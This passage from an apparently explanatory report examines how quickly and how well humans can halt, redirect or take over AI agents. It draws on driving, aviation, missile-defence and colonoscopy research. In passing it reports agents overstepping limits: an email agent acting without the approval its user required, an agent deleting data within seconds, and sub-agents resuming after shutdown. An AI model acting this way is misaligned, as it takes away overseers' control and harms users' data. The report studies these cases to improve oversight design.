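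The researchers would need to record harm and completed work separately, along with the time someone spends restarting halted jobs. A third group, free to choose between halting and redirecting, would show whether people can tell which of their corrections are safe to send.

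## How long does it take a human to intervene?

An overseer who finds an agent's error still has to act before the harm occurs. The delay has five parts. The overseer notices that something is wrong, understands what it is, decides what to do and operates a control, and then the system responds. A stop works if these times add up to less than the time to harm:

t_notice + t_understand + t_decide + t_act + t_system < t_harm

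A takeover adds two terms to the left side: the time to rebuild context and the time to do the work. To rebuild context, the overseer has to find out what the agent has done, what it was about to do and what state it has left things in.

### Why a pause should come first

Once the error begins in the copying job, the agent corrupts 50 records every second. Suppose the overseer takes 20 seconds to notice the wrong addresses and recognise the problem, 5 seconds to decide to stop the agent, and 2 seconds to press the button and wait for the halt to take effect. In those 27 seconds the agent corrupts 1,350 records, most of them before the overseer recognises the problem. Halving those first 20 seconds would save 500 records, while an instant halt would save at most 100.

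Suppose the overseer takes over instead, and needs another 90 seconds to find the right column and start a corrected script. If the agent keeps running, it corrupts 5,850 records over 117 seconds. Only 6,000 records were left to copy when the error began, so the takeover saves just 150. If the overseer pauses the agent first, the loss falls back to 1,350 records, because the agent copies nothing during those 90 seconds.

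| Response | Seconds of faulty copying | Records corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Halt, or pause and then take over | 27 | 1,350 |
| Pause that lets the current batch finish | 30 | 1,500 |
| Typed correction, without a pause | 50 | 2,500 |
| Takeover while the agent keeps running | 117 | 5,850 |

The third row assumes that the overseer spends 20 seconds writing the message, that the message reaches the model when the current batch of 500 ends, and that the agent then gets everything right. The overseer should therefore pause the run before taking over, and usually before typing a correction too, unless pausing is dangerous. If the overseer was wrong to pause, they can resume the run with little time lost.

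Corrupted records can sometimes be repaired before they cause irreversible harm. If a delivery program first reads the new addresses at midnight, the time to harm may be several hours, and even a slow takeover can happen before then. The delay still leaves the overseer with more repair work.

### How quickly drivers respond

Researchers have timed many takeovers in partly automated cars, where the driver has to resume control when the system reaches its limits. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combines 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time here is the time from a takeover request, or the appearance of a hazard, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. The 520 results, each an average for a group of drivers, ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. A car at 70 mph travels 85 metres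 in that time.

Some of the studies compared two conditions directly, which gives a better idea of what causes the differences:

| Change in conditions | Average effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the deadline | +1.35 s |
| Driver holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Driver doing a visual task, hands free | +0.29 s |
| A takeover request, compared with none | −0.58 s |
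| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |

The first row shows that people take longer to respond when they have more time. Drivers took 0.87 seconds on average to brake for a bright red stop sign, but almost 20 seconds when they had a one-minute countdown. The long times therefore don't show that drivers couldn't have responded sooner. The last row shows that experiments in general can underestimate response times, because participants who have practised a takeover are faster than they would be in a first, unexpected failure.

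Nearly all of these studies used simulators. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) compares them with 1,143 takeovers in real cars, reported by four manufacturers, which took an average of only 1.14 seconds. The people in those cars were probably test drivers whose job was to watch the road, so ordinary drivers may take longer.

Averages also hide the slowest people. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that individual times could have been much longer than the means in the meta-analysis, and that collisions are the outliers. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) observed 26 people aged 20 to 52 in non-urgent simulated driving at 70 mph, with and without a distracting task, according to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Over to You, Automation* (2017). The University of Southampton's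 *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports takeover times of 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. The researchers advised designers to consider this range as well as the average. A deadline based on an average of about three seconds would be too short for many drivers.

### Touching the wheel and having control

A driver who has touched the wheel may not yet be driving well. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) tracked 37 drivers in a simulator for a minute after the automation switched off. In one drive, the automation switched off every six minutes, so drivers could learn to expect it. In another, it switched off when the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds or more.

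In both drives, people made few steering corrections for the first ten seconds or so, then a burst of them, and their steering became stable only after 35 to 40 seconds. At 70 mph, a car travels more than a kilometre in that time. People's eyes settled on the road sooner when they could predict the handover. Unsteady steering is not necessarily dangerous, however. The car's position within its lane varied by about 0.3 metres after a predictable handover and 0.5 metres after an unpredictable one. That difference could be due to chance.

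Recent work treats how quickly drivers respond and how well they control the vehicle as separate results. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that a fast response can come with abrupt braking, a smaller safety margin or a large sideways movement. The paper's experiment, which added a peppermint scent to the usual warning sound, is too small to be conclusive, with 33 usable trials from 18 people, but the argument for measuring both speed and control does not depend on it.

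Liang and colleagues build the same distinction into a design rule:

time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer is the time a driver has after the first deliberate input to steady the car and complete the manoeuvre. Calculations from the time budgets recommended in earlier experiments give an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6.00 seconds. By this estimate, the first response takes less than a third of the time a driver needs. But a longer budget is not always better, because drivers may dismiss a very early request to take over as a false alarm.

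For an AI agent, the first response might be the click that pauses it or takes control, and the buffer would cover the overseer's first few commands. An overseer who has just taken over a database job is likely to make mistakes in those commands. Pausing the agent reduces the time pressure, but the overseer still has to learn what state the database is in.

### Braking compared with steering

Braking is the driver's nearest equivalent to a stop, and steering resembles redirection or takeover. Most takeover studies cannot compare the two as first responses because they stop the clock at whichever comes first. Zhang and colleagues did group results by what the situation required:

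| What the driver had to do | Average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Keep the car steady on a straight road | 3.43 s |
| Make one particular response, by braking or steering | 2.34 s |
| Decide whether to brake or steer | 2.66 s |

The extra 0.32 seconds in the last row may be the time drivers spent choosing what to do. But the situations also differed in urgency, which probably explains why the easiest task has the longest time. The 0.87-second response to the stop sign suggests that drivers can brake very quickly when they know in advance that braking is the only thing to do.

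A person can intervene quickly but poorly. Venturer's *Literature Review of Handover Issues*, from a British driverless car project, describes a 2009 experiment by Merat and Jamson in which drivers responded to the handover signal immediately but braked less effectively than people who had been driving all along. The review attributes this to reduced situation awareness. Overseers probably need to regain some context even to stop an agent, though less than they need to steer it.

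The type of hazard also affects how drivers respond. In a simulator experiment reported in *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026), drivers met either a pedestrian or a crash that blocked the road. The pedestrian led to longer and more variable manoeuvres, while conversation and a memory task had smaller effects. This fits the meta-analysis, in which handheld devices slowed drivers a great deal and purely mental tasks made no significant difference. The experiment suggests that an overseer's delay will depend heavily on the kind of error, so a response time measured on one kind may not apply to another.

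### What happens when the driver does not respond

Regulators have had to choose a number despite this variation. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) sets one in UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane and control its speed on motorways at up to 130 km/h. The regulation entered into force in January 2021 (United Nations, 2020).

When the system needs the driver, it issues a transition demand and keeps driving. It must strengthen the warning within four seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car begins a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, in which it slows down, switches on its hazard lights and stops in the safest place it can reach. It must wait at least ten seconds after the demand starts before beginning this manoeuvre, except in a severe failure, when it may begin at once.

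Ten seconds is nearly four times the average in Zhang and colleagues' data. But it is less than half the longest time in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment, and far less than the drivers in Merat and colleagues' study needed to steer steadily. The regulation can allow for drivers who are slow to take over because the car stops itself if nobody does.

At 130 km/h the car travels 361 metres in ten seconds. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, the limit the regulation aims for in normal conditions, takes another nine seconds and 163 metres. When the system can foresee a problem, the regulation requires it to demand that the driver take over early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. At 130 km/h, that means at least 19 seconds and 524 metres ahead.

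Designers of AI agents could use this sequence of a warning, a period of continued safe operation and an automatic stop. But ten seconds would be an arbitrary choice for an agent, and continued operation is safe only if the agent can keep working without making the problem worse. The copying agent would make the problem worse by continuing, so it should pause as soon as it asks for help.

### Vetoes over Patriot missiles

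The Patriot air defence system shows what can happen when a machine acts so fast that people have little time to think. In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American fighter, killing three aircrew. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that the batteries also appear to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory puts friendly fire at 18% of Patriot engagements, which matches two of the eleven targets shot down.

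A crew has to work within the flight time of an incoming missile. In teaching slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), radar and other sensors have 20 seconds to supply information about a launch. An officer then has to confirm the launch, check where the missile will land and establish that the target is hostile. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that operation was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software, in a design meant for heavy missile attacks (quoted in MIT Technology Review).

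A person can press a button in that time, but a useful veto also requires a reason to doubt the machine. The equipment for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones performed very poorly, and the batteries had little or no contact with the radar planes tracking friendly aircraft. The crews could probably have acted in time if they had known that the software was wrong, but they had no quick way to find out.

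More time alone might not have been enough, since a crew with an extra minute would still have lacked the information from the radar planes. According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*, the Army laboratory recommended redesigning the automation around effective operator control and re-examining how much expertise crews need.

The same problem arises with an AI agent that displays "deleting old records in 10 seconds" beside a cancel button. Ten seconds is enough time to click the button but not to check whether the records are old. An overseer who cannot check has to choose between cancelling every deletion and trusting the agent.

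### Agents that work faster than people read

An overseer who relies on an agent's trace can fall behind even when nothing is wrong. Suppose the copying agent writes 120 words about each batch, including its command, the output and its stated reason. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, each entry takes 30 seconds to read, but the agent finishes a batch every ten seconds.

The ninth batch is the first faulty one. An overseer who reads every entry in order finishes reading the ninth 280 seconds after the run began, which is 80 seconds after the agent has copied the last record. An overseer who always skips to the newest entry does better, reading batches 1, 4, 7 and 10 and finishing the tenth 50 seconds after the error began. By then, the agent has corrupted 2,500 records.

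Skipping entries works here because the error repeats in every later batch. It would work badly for a single harmful action, such as a deletion, because there is a two-thirds chance that the overseer never reads that entry. An alert for deletions would help more than faster reading, but only if the designer anticipated which actions to flag.

### Approval queues and one person watching many agents

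Under management by consent, a slow human delays the work instead of allowing the harm. The delay can grow quickly when one person answers for several agents. Suppose each agent sends a request every five minutes on average and carries on with other work while it waits, and the overseer needs 30 seconds on average for a decision. In the simplest queueing model, where arrivals and decision times both vary at random, the average time from request to answer is

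W = 1 / (μ − λ)

Here μ is the number of requests the overseer can answer per minute, which is two, and λ is the number that arrive per minute. With five agents, λ is 1, and an agent waits one minute on average for an answer. With nine agents, λ is 1.8, and the average wait is five minutes. With ten agents, requests arrive as fast as the overseer can answer them, and the queue grows without limit.

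Under management by exception, the same queue becomes a safety problem. Suppose each agent acts after 60 seconds unless the overseer objects, and the overseer takes the requests in order. Although the overseer can formally veto every action, the chance that an agent acts before the overseer has reached a decision is e^−(μ−λ), which is 37% with five agents and 82% with nine.

Pilots in Olson and Sarter's study missed more conflicts under time pressure. Reducing the number of requests or reviewing irreversible actions first is therefore safer than having overseers keep up by deciding faster.

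Research on ships gives some idea of how people cope with several systems at once. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) cites a controlled study in which operators on shore performed worse with three vessels than with one. Their performance also differed materially depending on whether they had 20 or 60 seconds to respond. Other work cited in the paper found that taking over an automated inland vessel can take more than 20 seconds even in simplified situations. Remote operators of driverless cars face a similar problem, which a later section covers.

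### When nobody is watching

An overseer may also be in a meeting or asleep. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched their agents work. If someone checks an agent every 15 minutes, an error that begins at a random moment goes unseen for seven and a half minutes on average. The entire copying job takes less than half that time, so someone checking at that interval would usually see only the finished result.

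Regulation 157 requires the car to check that the driver is available before a problem arises. The car treats the driver as unavailable unless at least two signs, such as blinking and deliberate head movements, have confirmed availability within the past 30 seconds. If the driver is unavailable, the car gives a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand. A harness could similarly ask for a response before a risky stage of a task and pause the agent if none arrives. However, someone can click to confirm their presence without having read anything, so a click is weaker evidence of availability than it seems.

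Pausing is harder when the system is moving. For boats, Christensen and colleagues propose a holding manoeuvre. When an alert goes off, an AI model interprets the camera view and either chooses a cautious movement from a set that software has already screened or keeps the boat where it is. The operator can override it at any moment with a joystick. Models that answered in under ten seconds interpreted the scenes almost as well as slower ones. Speed matters because the model's delay uses up some of the time the manoeuvre is meant to give the operator.

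### Which times come from agents?

The best figures for agents measure how quickly the agent acts or responds, rather than how long a human takes to intervene. In the PocketOS deletion, the time to harm was nine seconds, but that is only one incident. InterruptBench counted the actions an agent needed after a correction rather than the time they took, and ten actions could take a few seconds or many minutes, depending on the tools.

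How long humans take to intervene is less certain. Summer Yue's chat shows about a minute between her question to the agent and her first instruction to stop, but she was already suspicious when she asked, so the chat doesn't show how long she took to notice the problem. Anthropic's data on Claude Code shows how often and why users interrupt, but not how long an error had been running when they did.

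The estimates for understanding an error and rebuilding context therefore rest mainly on data from drivers and ship operators, and the 20, 5 and 90 seconds in the copying example are assumptions. Drivers' response times are probably shorter than overseers would need for many agent tasks. A driver usually gets an alarm, sees the hazard through the windscreen and has practised the response for years, while an agent's overseer may have to find a wrong column in a long trace without any alarm. But unlike a driver at 70 mph, the overseer of a copying job can often pause it while working out what to do.

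## Why do automated systems surprise the people who oversee them?

An overseer who pauses an agent still has to work out what it was doing, and may start from a wrong belief about how it works. Aviation researchers studied this problem after airliners with much more cockpit automation came into service in the 1980s. An *automation surprise* happens when a system does something its overseer did not expect, or fails to do something the overseer expected. Later papers often take the term from a handbook chapter, *Automation surprises* (Sarter, Woods and Billings, 1997). *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) summarises the simulator studies, surveys and incident reports behind the chapter. Pilots describing incidents asked questions such as "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?"

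### How a surprise develops

A *mode* is a setting that changes how a system behaves. In 1988 an Airbus A320 almost landed three miles short of London's Gatwick airport. According to a list of incidents from MITRE, a US research organisation, the crew had programmed a three-degree descent path, but the aircraft was in a mode that controls vertical speed.

Pilots do not choose every change of mode. In an *indirect mode change*, the system changes its own behaviour because of its internal logic, sensor readings or interpretation of something the pilot did. The display shows the new mode, but pilots often miss it. The Flight Safety Foundation (2008) quotes Boeing research in which pilots did not detect 30 to 40% of mode changes, even though a green box briefly highlighted each one.

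Experience only partly prevents these surprises. In two cockpit studies published in 1993, Sarter and Woods found that pilots became proficient in standard operations, but pilots with considerable experience still had trouble tracking what the flight management system was doing in some situations and did not fully understand how it worked. The researchers attributed these problems partly to opaque interfaces.

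Woods and Sarter conclude that surprises are most likely when three conditions coincide: the system acts without having just received an instruction, the person has a wrong or incomplete mental model of it, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Pilots usually discover the mismatch from the aircraft's behaviour rather than the displays, for example when the aircraft flies through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then they may have little time to recover. Researchers can study crashes to learn how a surprise develops, but they can't use them to estimate how often surprises occur, because most of these breakdowns have no serious consequences.

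### Asiana Airlines Flight 214

On July 6, 2013, a Boeing 777 crashed while landing at San Francisco in clear weather. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and the NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* sets out what happened:

1. Five nautical miles from the runway, the aircraft was well above the correct approach path. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode called flight level change speed.
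2. The aircraft was below the altitude selected in the autopilot, so in this mode it began to climb.
3. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This switched the autothrottle, which had been controlling airspeed, to a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control airspeed.
4. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change.
5. At 500 feet, the speed was exactly right at 137 knots, but it had been falling rapidly. The engines were still at idle, and the aircraft was descending at 1,200 feet a minute instead of about 700.
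6. At about 200 feet, the crew realised that they were too low and too slow. They did not try to abandon the landing until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer climb away.

The aircraft struck a seawall, and three of the 291 passengers died.

An investigator on the case writes in HindSight (2014) that the word HOLD appeared in green in front of each pilot. The pilot flying, a trainee, believed that the autothrottle was "always working", even in HOLD mode, according to UPI's *NTSB* (2013). Two classmates recalled an instructor warning them that the autothrottle would not re-engage by itself. FlightGlobal reports that other 777 and 787 pilots shared the trainee's misunderstanding. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report AAR 14 01* (2014) attributes the loss of speed control to a "faulty mental model" and recommends both simpler design and better training.

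The pilot helped cause the surprise by disconnecting the autopilot and overriding the autothrottle, which left the aircraft in a combination of modes the pilot did not understand.

### Air France Flight 447

On June 1, 2009, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic while the captain rested and two co-pilots flew. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The final report of the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, reconstructs the next four and a half minutes.

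| Time after disconnection | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | One co-pilot takes the controls and begins to raise the nose. The flight controls switch to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. |
| 11 seconds | The other co-pilot says "we've lost the speeds". |
| 46 seconds | A stall warning begins to sound continuously. The pilot flying applies full thrust and keeps raising the nose. |
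| 92 seconds | The other co-pilot takes control. The first takes it back almost at once, without saying so. |
| 97 seconds | The captain returns to the cockpit. |
| 263 seconds | The recording ends. |

All 228 people aboard died. In a stall, a wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The stall warning sounded for 54 seconds without either co-pilot mentioning it. The BEA thinks the pilot flying may have believed that the aircraft was going too fast. The flight director is a set of guide bars that shows pilots where to point the aircraft. It disappeared and came back in a different mode, and at times it indicated that the nose should go up.

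The stall warning was also confusing. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the software rejected the readings the warning depended on, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot later began to correct the stall by lowering the nose, the readings became valid and the warning sounded again.

The speed readings were wrong for only 29 seconds on the left-hand display and at most 61 seconds on the right-hand one. But the aircraft left its safe flying range in less than a minute, and the BEA concluded that the crew probably never understood that they had lost only their speed readings. Automation was only part of the explanation, since neither co-pilot had trained to fly manually at high altitude or to handle unreliable speed readings there, and cooperation between them broke down.

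The autopilot in effect stopped itself and forced the crew to take over. An aircraft cannot pause in flight, so the crew had to fly it while working out what state it was in.

### Strong, silent and hard to direct

Dekker and Woods (2024), in *Wrong, Strong, and Silent*, trace such failures to literal-minded automation, a system that cannot tell whether its model of the world matches the world it is in. It may take actions that suit its model but cause harm in the real situation. They call a system *strong* if it has the authority to act on its own, and *silent* if people cannot easily see what it is doing or about to do. The danger grows if the system is also hard to redirect. Their main example is the 737 MAX. The pilots on the first flight that crashed did not know the plane had the software that was pushing its nose down.

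Dekker and Woods argue that overseers need effective ways to redirect automation before they have to resort to manual control. This supports oversight that includes steering, but the evidence comes from accidents, so we can't infer from it how much redirection would reduce the risk. They call that risk "out-of-control", a stronger claim than a few accidents can establish.

### Similar surprises with AI agents

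When OpenClaw lost Summer Yue's instruction to wait, her email agent went through something close to an indirect mode change. It switched from management by consent to acting without approval, which Yue had not asked for. At PocketOS, the founder had a wrong mental model of what the access token allowed, so the agent was stronger, in Dekker and Woods's sense, than the founder realised. Sub-agents could cause a similar surprise, because an overseer who kills OpenClaw's process may not expect the software to resume them after a restart.

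It can also be unclear who has control after a person hands a task back to an agent. The agent may overwrite the person's edits, as GPT-5.5 usually did with the mistaken edits in SWE-Touch, so someone who corrects a file and then resumes the agent can't assume the correction will survive.

Drivers describe confusion over control more directly. Perry and Ammari (2026), in *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, interviewed 16 Americans who owned partly automated cars, 12 of them Teslas. Some found it easy to predict when the car would hand back control, but others did not. One was on a six-lane highway in heavy traffic when the system turned off. Another said the system could disengage at a sharp bend on a country road because it couldn't see around the corner, just when an inattentive driver would be least ready to take over.

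Drivers also took control by accident. Lightly touching the brake switched the system off. One driver had to keep some pressure on the steering wheel to show that someone was there, but gripping it too firmly caused a takeover. The driver's reaction was "Oh, I didn't want it." These are recollections from a small and mostly male sample, without vehicle logs to confirm them, but they show that the same movement can signal either that the driver is watching or that the driver is taking control, depending on its force.

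### Finding errors in an agent's trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on weak feedback from AI agents. It describes three studies, each with 12 people, using Magentic-UI, which shows the overseer a trace of planned steps, actions, summaries and screenshots. All participants worked at a large technology firm and were familiar with agents.

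In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. They could edit the agent's plan, take over its browser and approve important actions. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common fault, which happened six times, was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed.

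The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington state, which affected the price. Only two participants noticed this unstated assumption, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. In another task, according to the trace, the agent had added three items to a food order. The participant believed this, but the basket contained only two.

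The second study compared three shorter ways of presenting a finished run. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps, a cited summary linked its statements to screenshots, and a specification listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants correctly assessed 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the cited summary and 65% with the specification. Each design was used with different tasks, so the comparison is rough. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, which it can even when the agent has made a mistake in carrying out one of the steps.

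For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into the trace and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the original one. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

The researchers report the differences as *Hedges' g*, which expresses the gap between two averages relative to how much individual results vary:

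g = J × (M_new − M_old) / s

M_new and M_old are the averages with the new and original interfaces, s is the standard deviation, and J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for the tendency to overestimate effects in small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. For example, participants who correctly identified a wrong answer took an average of 271 seconds with the original interface and 230 with the new one. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds, so the difference is −0.67 standard deviations, and multiplying by J gives −0.65.

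| Measure | Original interface | New interface | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken when participants found an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 |
| Time taken over all answers | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 |
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Confidence when participants missed an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, and that accuracy rose slightly with the new one because they no longer rejected any correct answers, which added two correct judgments. They still missed 11 errors with the new interface, and were more confident when they missed them than they had been with the old one.

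With so few people, these effects are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved in finding errors runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so there may have been no real saving. The interval for confidence after a missed error runs from 0.01 to 1.88, which barely excludes zero.

The new interface may have made people overconfident because it repeated the agent's mistakes. The researchers prepared the checklist by hand from the agent's trace. If the trace wrongly recorded that the agent had met a requirement, the interface showed a green tick. As with the flight director on Air France 447, a clear display could make a wrong interpretation look right. A checklist that tested each requirement independently might work better, but the researchers did not try one.

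### Does surprise hurt steering more than stopping?

An overseer needs to know that something is wrong to stop a system, but to redirect it they also need to know what state it is in and which instruction will correct it. The Asiana crew could have decided to abandon the landing based on the idle engines and fast descent, without knowing that HOLD mode existed. To continue safely, they had to recognise that nothing was controlling the speed and control it themselves.

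The aquarium task shows a similar gap between noticing an error and correcting it. Three participants noticed that the price was an estimate, which was enough to reject the answer, but none of them obtained the right one. When two participants asked for resident prices, the agent did not fulfil both requests.

Time pressure widens this gap. Woods and Sarter describe an *escalation principle*: the more trouble a system is in, the more information people have to process to deal with it. An interface that is hard to use therefore takes the most effort when people have little attention to spare. "The most important thing to learn is when to click it off" was one comment about automation that they heard from airline training managers.

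Stop-only oversight can also surprise overseers. Yue knew that something was wrong, but she did not know that OpenClaw would accept only certain words as a stop command. An overseer may also halt a sound run because the agent's behaviour seems strange, as some participants did in the dark-pattern experiment. After a halt, someone still has to find out what state the work is in before restarting it, although they usually have more time to do so. Stopping was impossible on Air France 447, so the crew needed the knowledge that steering requires.

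A defender of steering can reply that people come to understand a system by exploring and correcting it. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that pilots needed more chances to explore how the automation worked. UPI reports that the instructor who warned the Asiana class about the autothrottle had learned about it from personal experience. In Olson's simulator research, pilots who entered clearances themselves knew more about the state of the aircraft than those who loaded them automatically.

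Perry and Ammari's interviews partly test this reply, because the drivers had owned their cars for at least six months and could take over at any time. They had learned where the automation tended to fail. One routinely took over at complicated junctions, and another knew that the car slowed too late when it left a highway for a rural road. But they often could not tell why. Several described "phantom braking", in which the car suddenly slows for no apparent reason. One driver blamed shadows from overpasses and another suggested an optical illusion, but neither could check.

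An overseer who knows where a system fails can often take over in time, but to choose a lasting correction, they usually need to know why it fails. The experienced pilots in Sarter and Woods's studies had extensive power to redirect their aircraft but still had gaps in their understanding. Trying out corrections probably helps most when the system shows what each one changed and mistakes do little harm. The overseer of the copying job, for example, could practise on a spare copy of the database.

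## Do overseers lose the ability to take over?

Practising on a spare copy of a database takes time, and an overseer whose agent rarely fails may see little reason to do it. *Skill decay* is the loss of an ability through lack of practice. An overseer can lose track of what an agent is doing within a single run, but skill decay may take months or years, and pausing the agent does not reverse it.

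### Bainbridge's argument

The classic account comes from Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper mainly about industrial process plants. The argument has five steps:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest, chiefly watching the system and taking over when it fails.
2. Taking over requires manual skill and knowledge of how the process behaves. Manual skill deteriorates without use, and people find it harder to recall knowledge they seldom use.
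3. Automation takes away the everyday work that kept both in practice, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now perform like an inexperienced one.
4. People have to take over when the process is behaving abnormally, which demands more skill than ordinary operation.
5. The more reliable the automation, the less practice people get. The most successful systems may therefore need the most investment in training.

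An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. If a correction doesn't work, an operator who is out of practice also can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the correction was wrong.

Bainbridge also worried about the next generation of operators. The first people to monitor automated plants had once run them by hand, and were "riding on" skills that their successors could not be expected to have.

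The argument is weaker where people can simply stop the process. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown for any process that is simple and cheap to shut down, and saw the main difficulty in systems such as aircraft, which someone has to keep under control.

### What each form of oversight needs

An overseer can lose the skill to do a task or the skill to notice an error in it. Someone who joined after an agent took over the task may never have learned it at all, and a refresher course won't help that person much. The powers of an overseer depend on these abilities to different degrees:

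| Power | Notice the error | Know what should happen instead | Do the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto or halt | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Redirection | Needed | Needed, along with a clear instruction | Not needed |
| Takeover | Needed | Needed | Needed |

To halt the copying job, the overseer only has to see that an address doesn't belong to a customer. To redirect the agent, the overseer must also know that the current addresses are in column F. To take over, the overseer must be able to write a working script.

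Skill decay can therefore do more damage when overseers can redirect an agent than when they can only stop it. In the earlier example of 100 copying jobs, the overseer noticed 15 of the agent's 20 harmful errors, and four of the 15 corrections went wrong. Suppose the overseer's skills fade, so that they notice only 12 errors and half of their corrections fail. Harmful outcomes rise from five to eight with the stop button and from nine to 14 with redirection. An overseer who knew their corrections had become unreliable could go back to just stopping the agent, but people may not notice their own decline.

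### Pilots who noticed faults but mishandled them

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a simulator test of 16 working Boeing 747 pilots. They averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying, most of it in highly automated aircraft.

The pilots still flew fairly well by hand, although only two said they ever practised with all the aids off. When they flew an arrival without the autopilot or the flight director, they left the assigned course once in 48 opportunities. They missed 15% of their assigned speeds and 10% of their assigned altitudes, compared with 8% and 2% on autopilot, but those differences could be due to chance.

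The pilots did worse at navigation, where they had to use radio beacons and charts instead of the flight computer. None of them practised this. Nearly all could still tune a beacon and fly to it, but seven of the 16 missed the point for abandoning the approach by at least two nautical miles, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot finished without a significant error. Usually, the pilots went wrong because they didn't consult the chart and work out what came next, which the flight computer normally does for them.

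The researchers also made three instruments fail, after secretly disabling the system that warns of such failures:

| Faulty instrument | Pilots who said something was wrong | Pilots who checked other instruments | Pilots who diagnosed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 |
| Heading indicator | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 |
| Airspeed | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 |

Pilots noticed a problem on 47 of 48 occasions, but they often noticed too late or didn't respond properly. Twelve followed the faulty altimeter more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When the airspeed readings failed, as they did on Air France 447, 15 pilots flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and eight set it off at least four times.

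If the same pattern holds for overseers of AI agents, they may keep their ability to notice problems longer than their ability to work out what to do about them. That would favour halting the agent over steering it. But pilots have a limited set of instruments to watch, and they probably expect trouble in an experiment, so someone overseeing an agent with a long trace may notice much less.

Casner and colleagues inferred the decline from the pilots' accounts of their training and from a 1971 experiment, in which participants largely kept their hand-eye skills after four months without flying, but not their memory for procedures. They did not test the pilots earlier in their careers or compare them with pilots who had flown by hand throughout.

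Roughly every two minutes, the researchers also asked pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (r = 0.56), and mind-wandering could statistically account for about 31% of the variation in errors. Perhaps pilots who stop following the automation lose their navigation skills, but weaker navigators may also be more inclined to let their minds wander.

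### Finding growths without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced such a system. The 19 doctors in the study had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

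| | Before AI | After its introduction, AI off | After its introduction, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Share in which the doctor found an adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Unassisted adenoma detection fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). This matters for stop-only oversight because finding an adenoma, like knowing when to stop an agent, depends on noticing a problem. If relying on AI makes people worse at noticing, giving them a simpler control won't compensate.

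However, the study was observational, and during the same six months Poland suspended its screening programme. This let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures nearly doubled. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex but had no data on how long doctors spent looking. The largest falls came at the two centres that started with the highest rates, where some decline was likely by chance alone. The number of advanced adenomas per procedure did not change.

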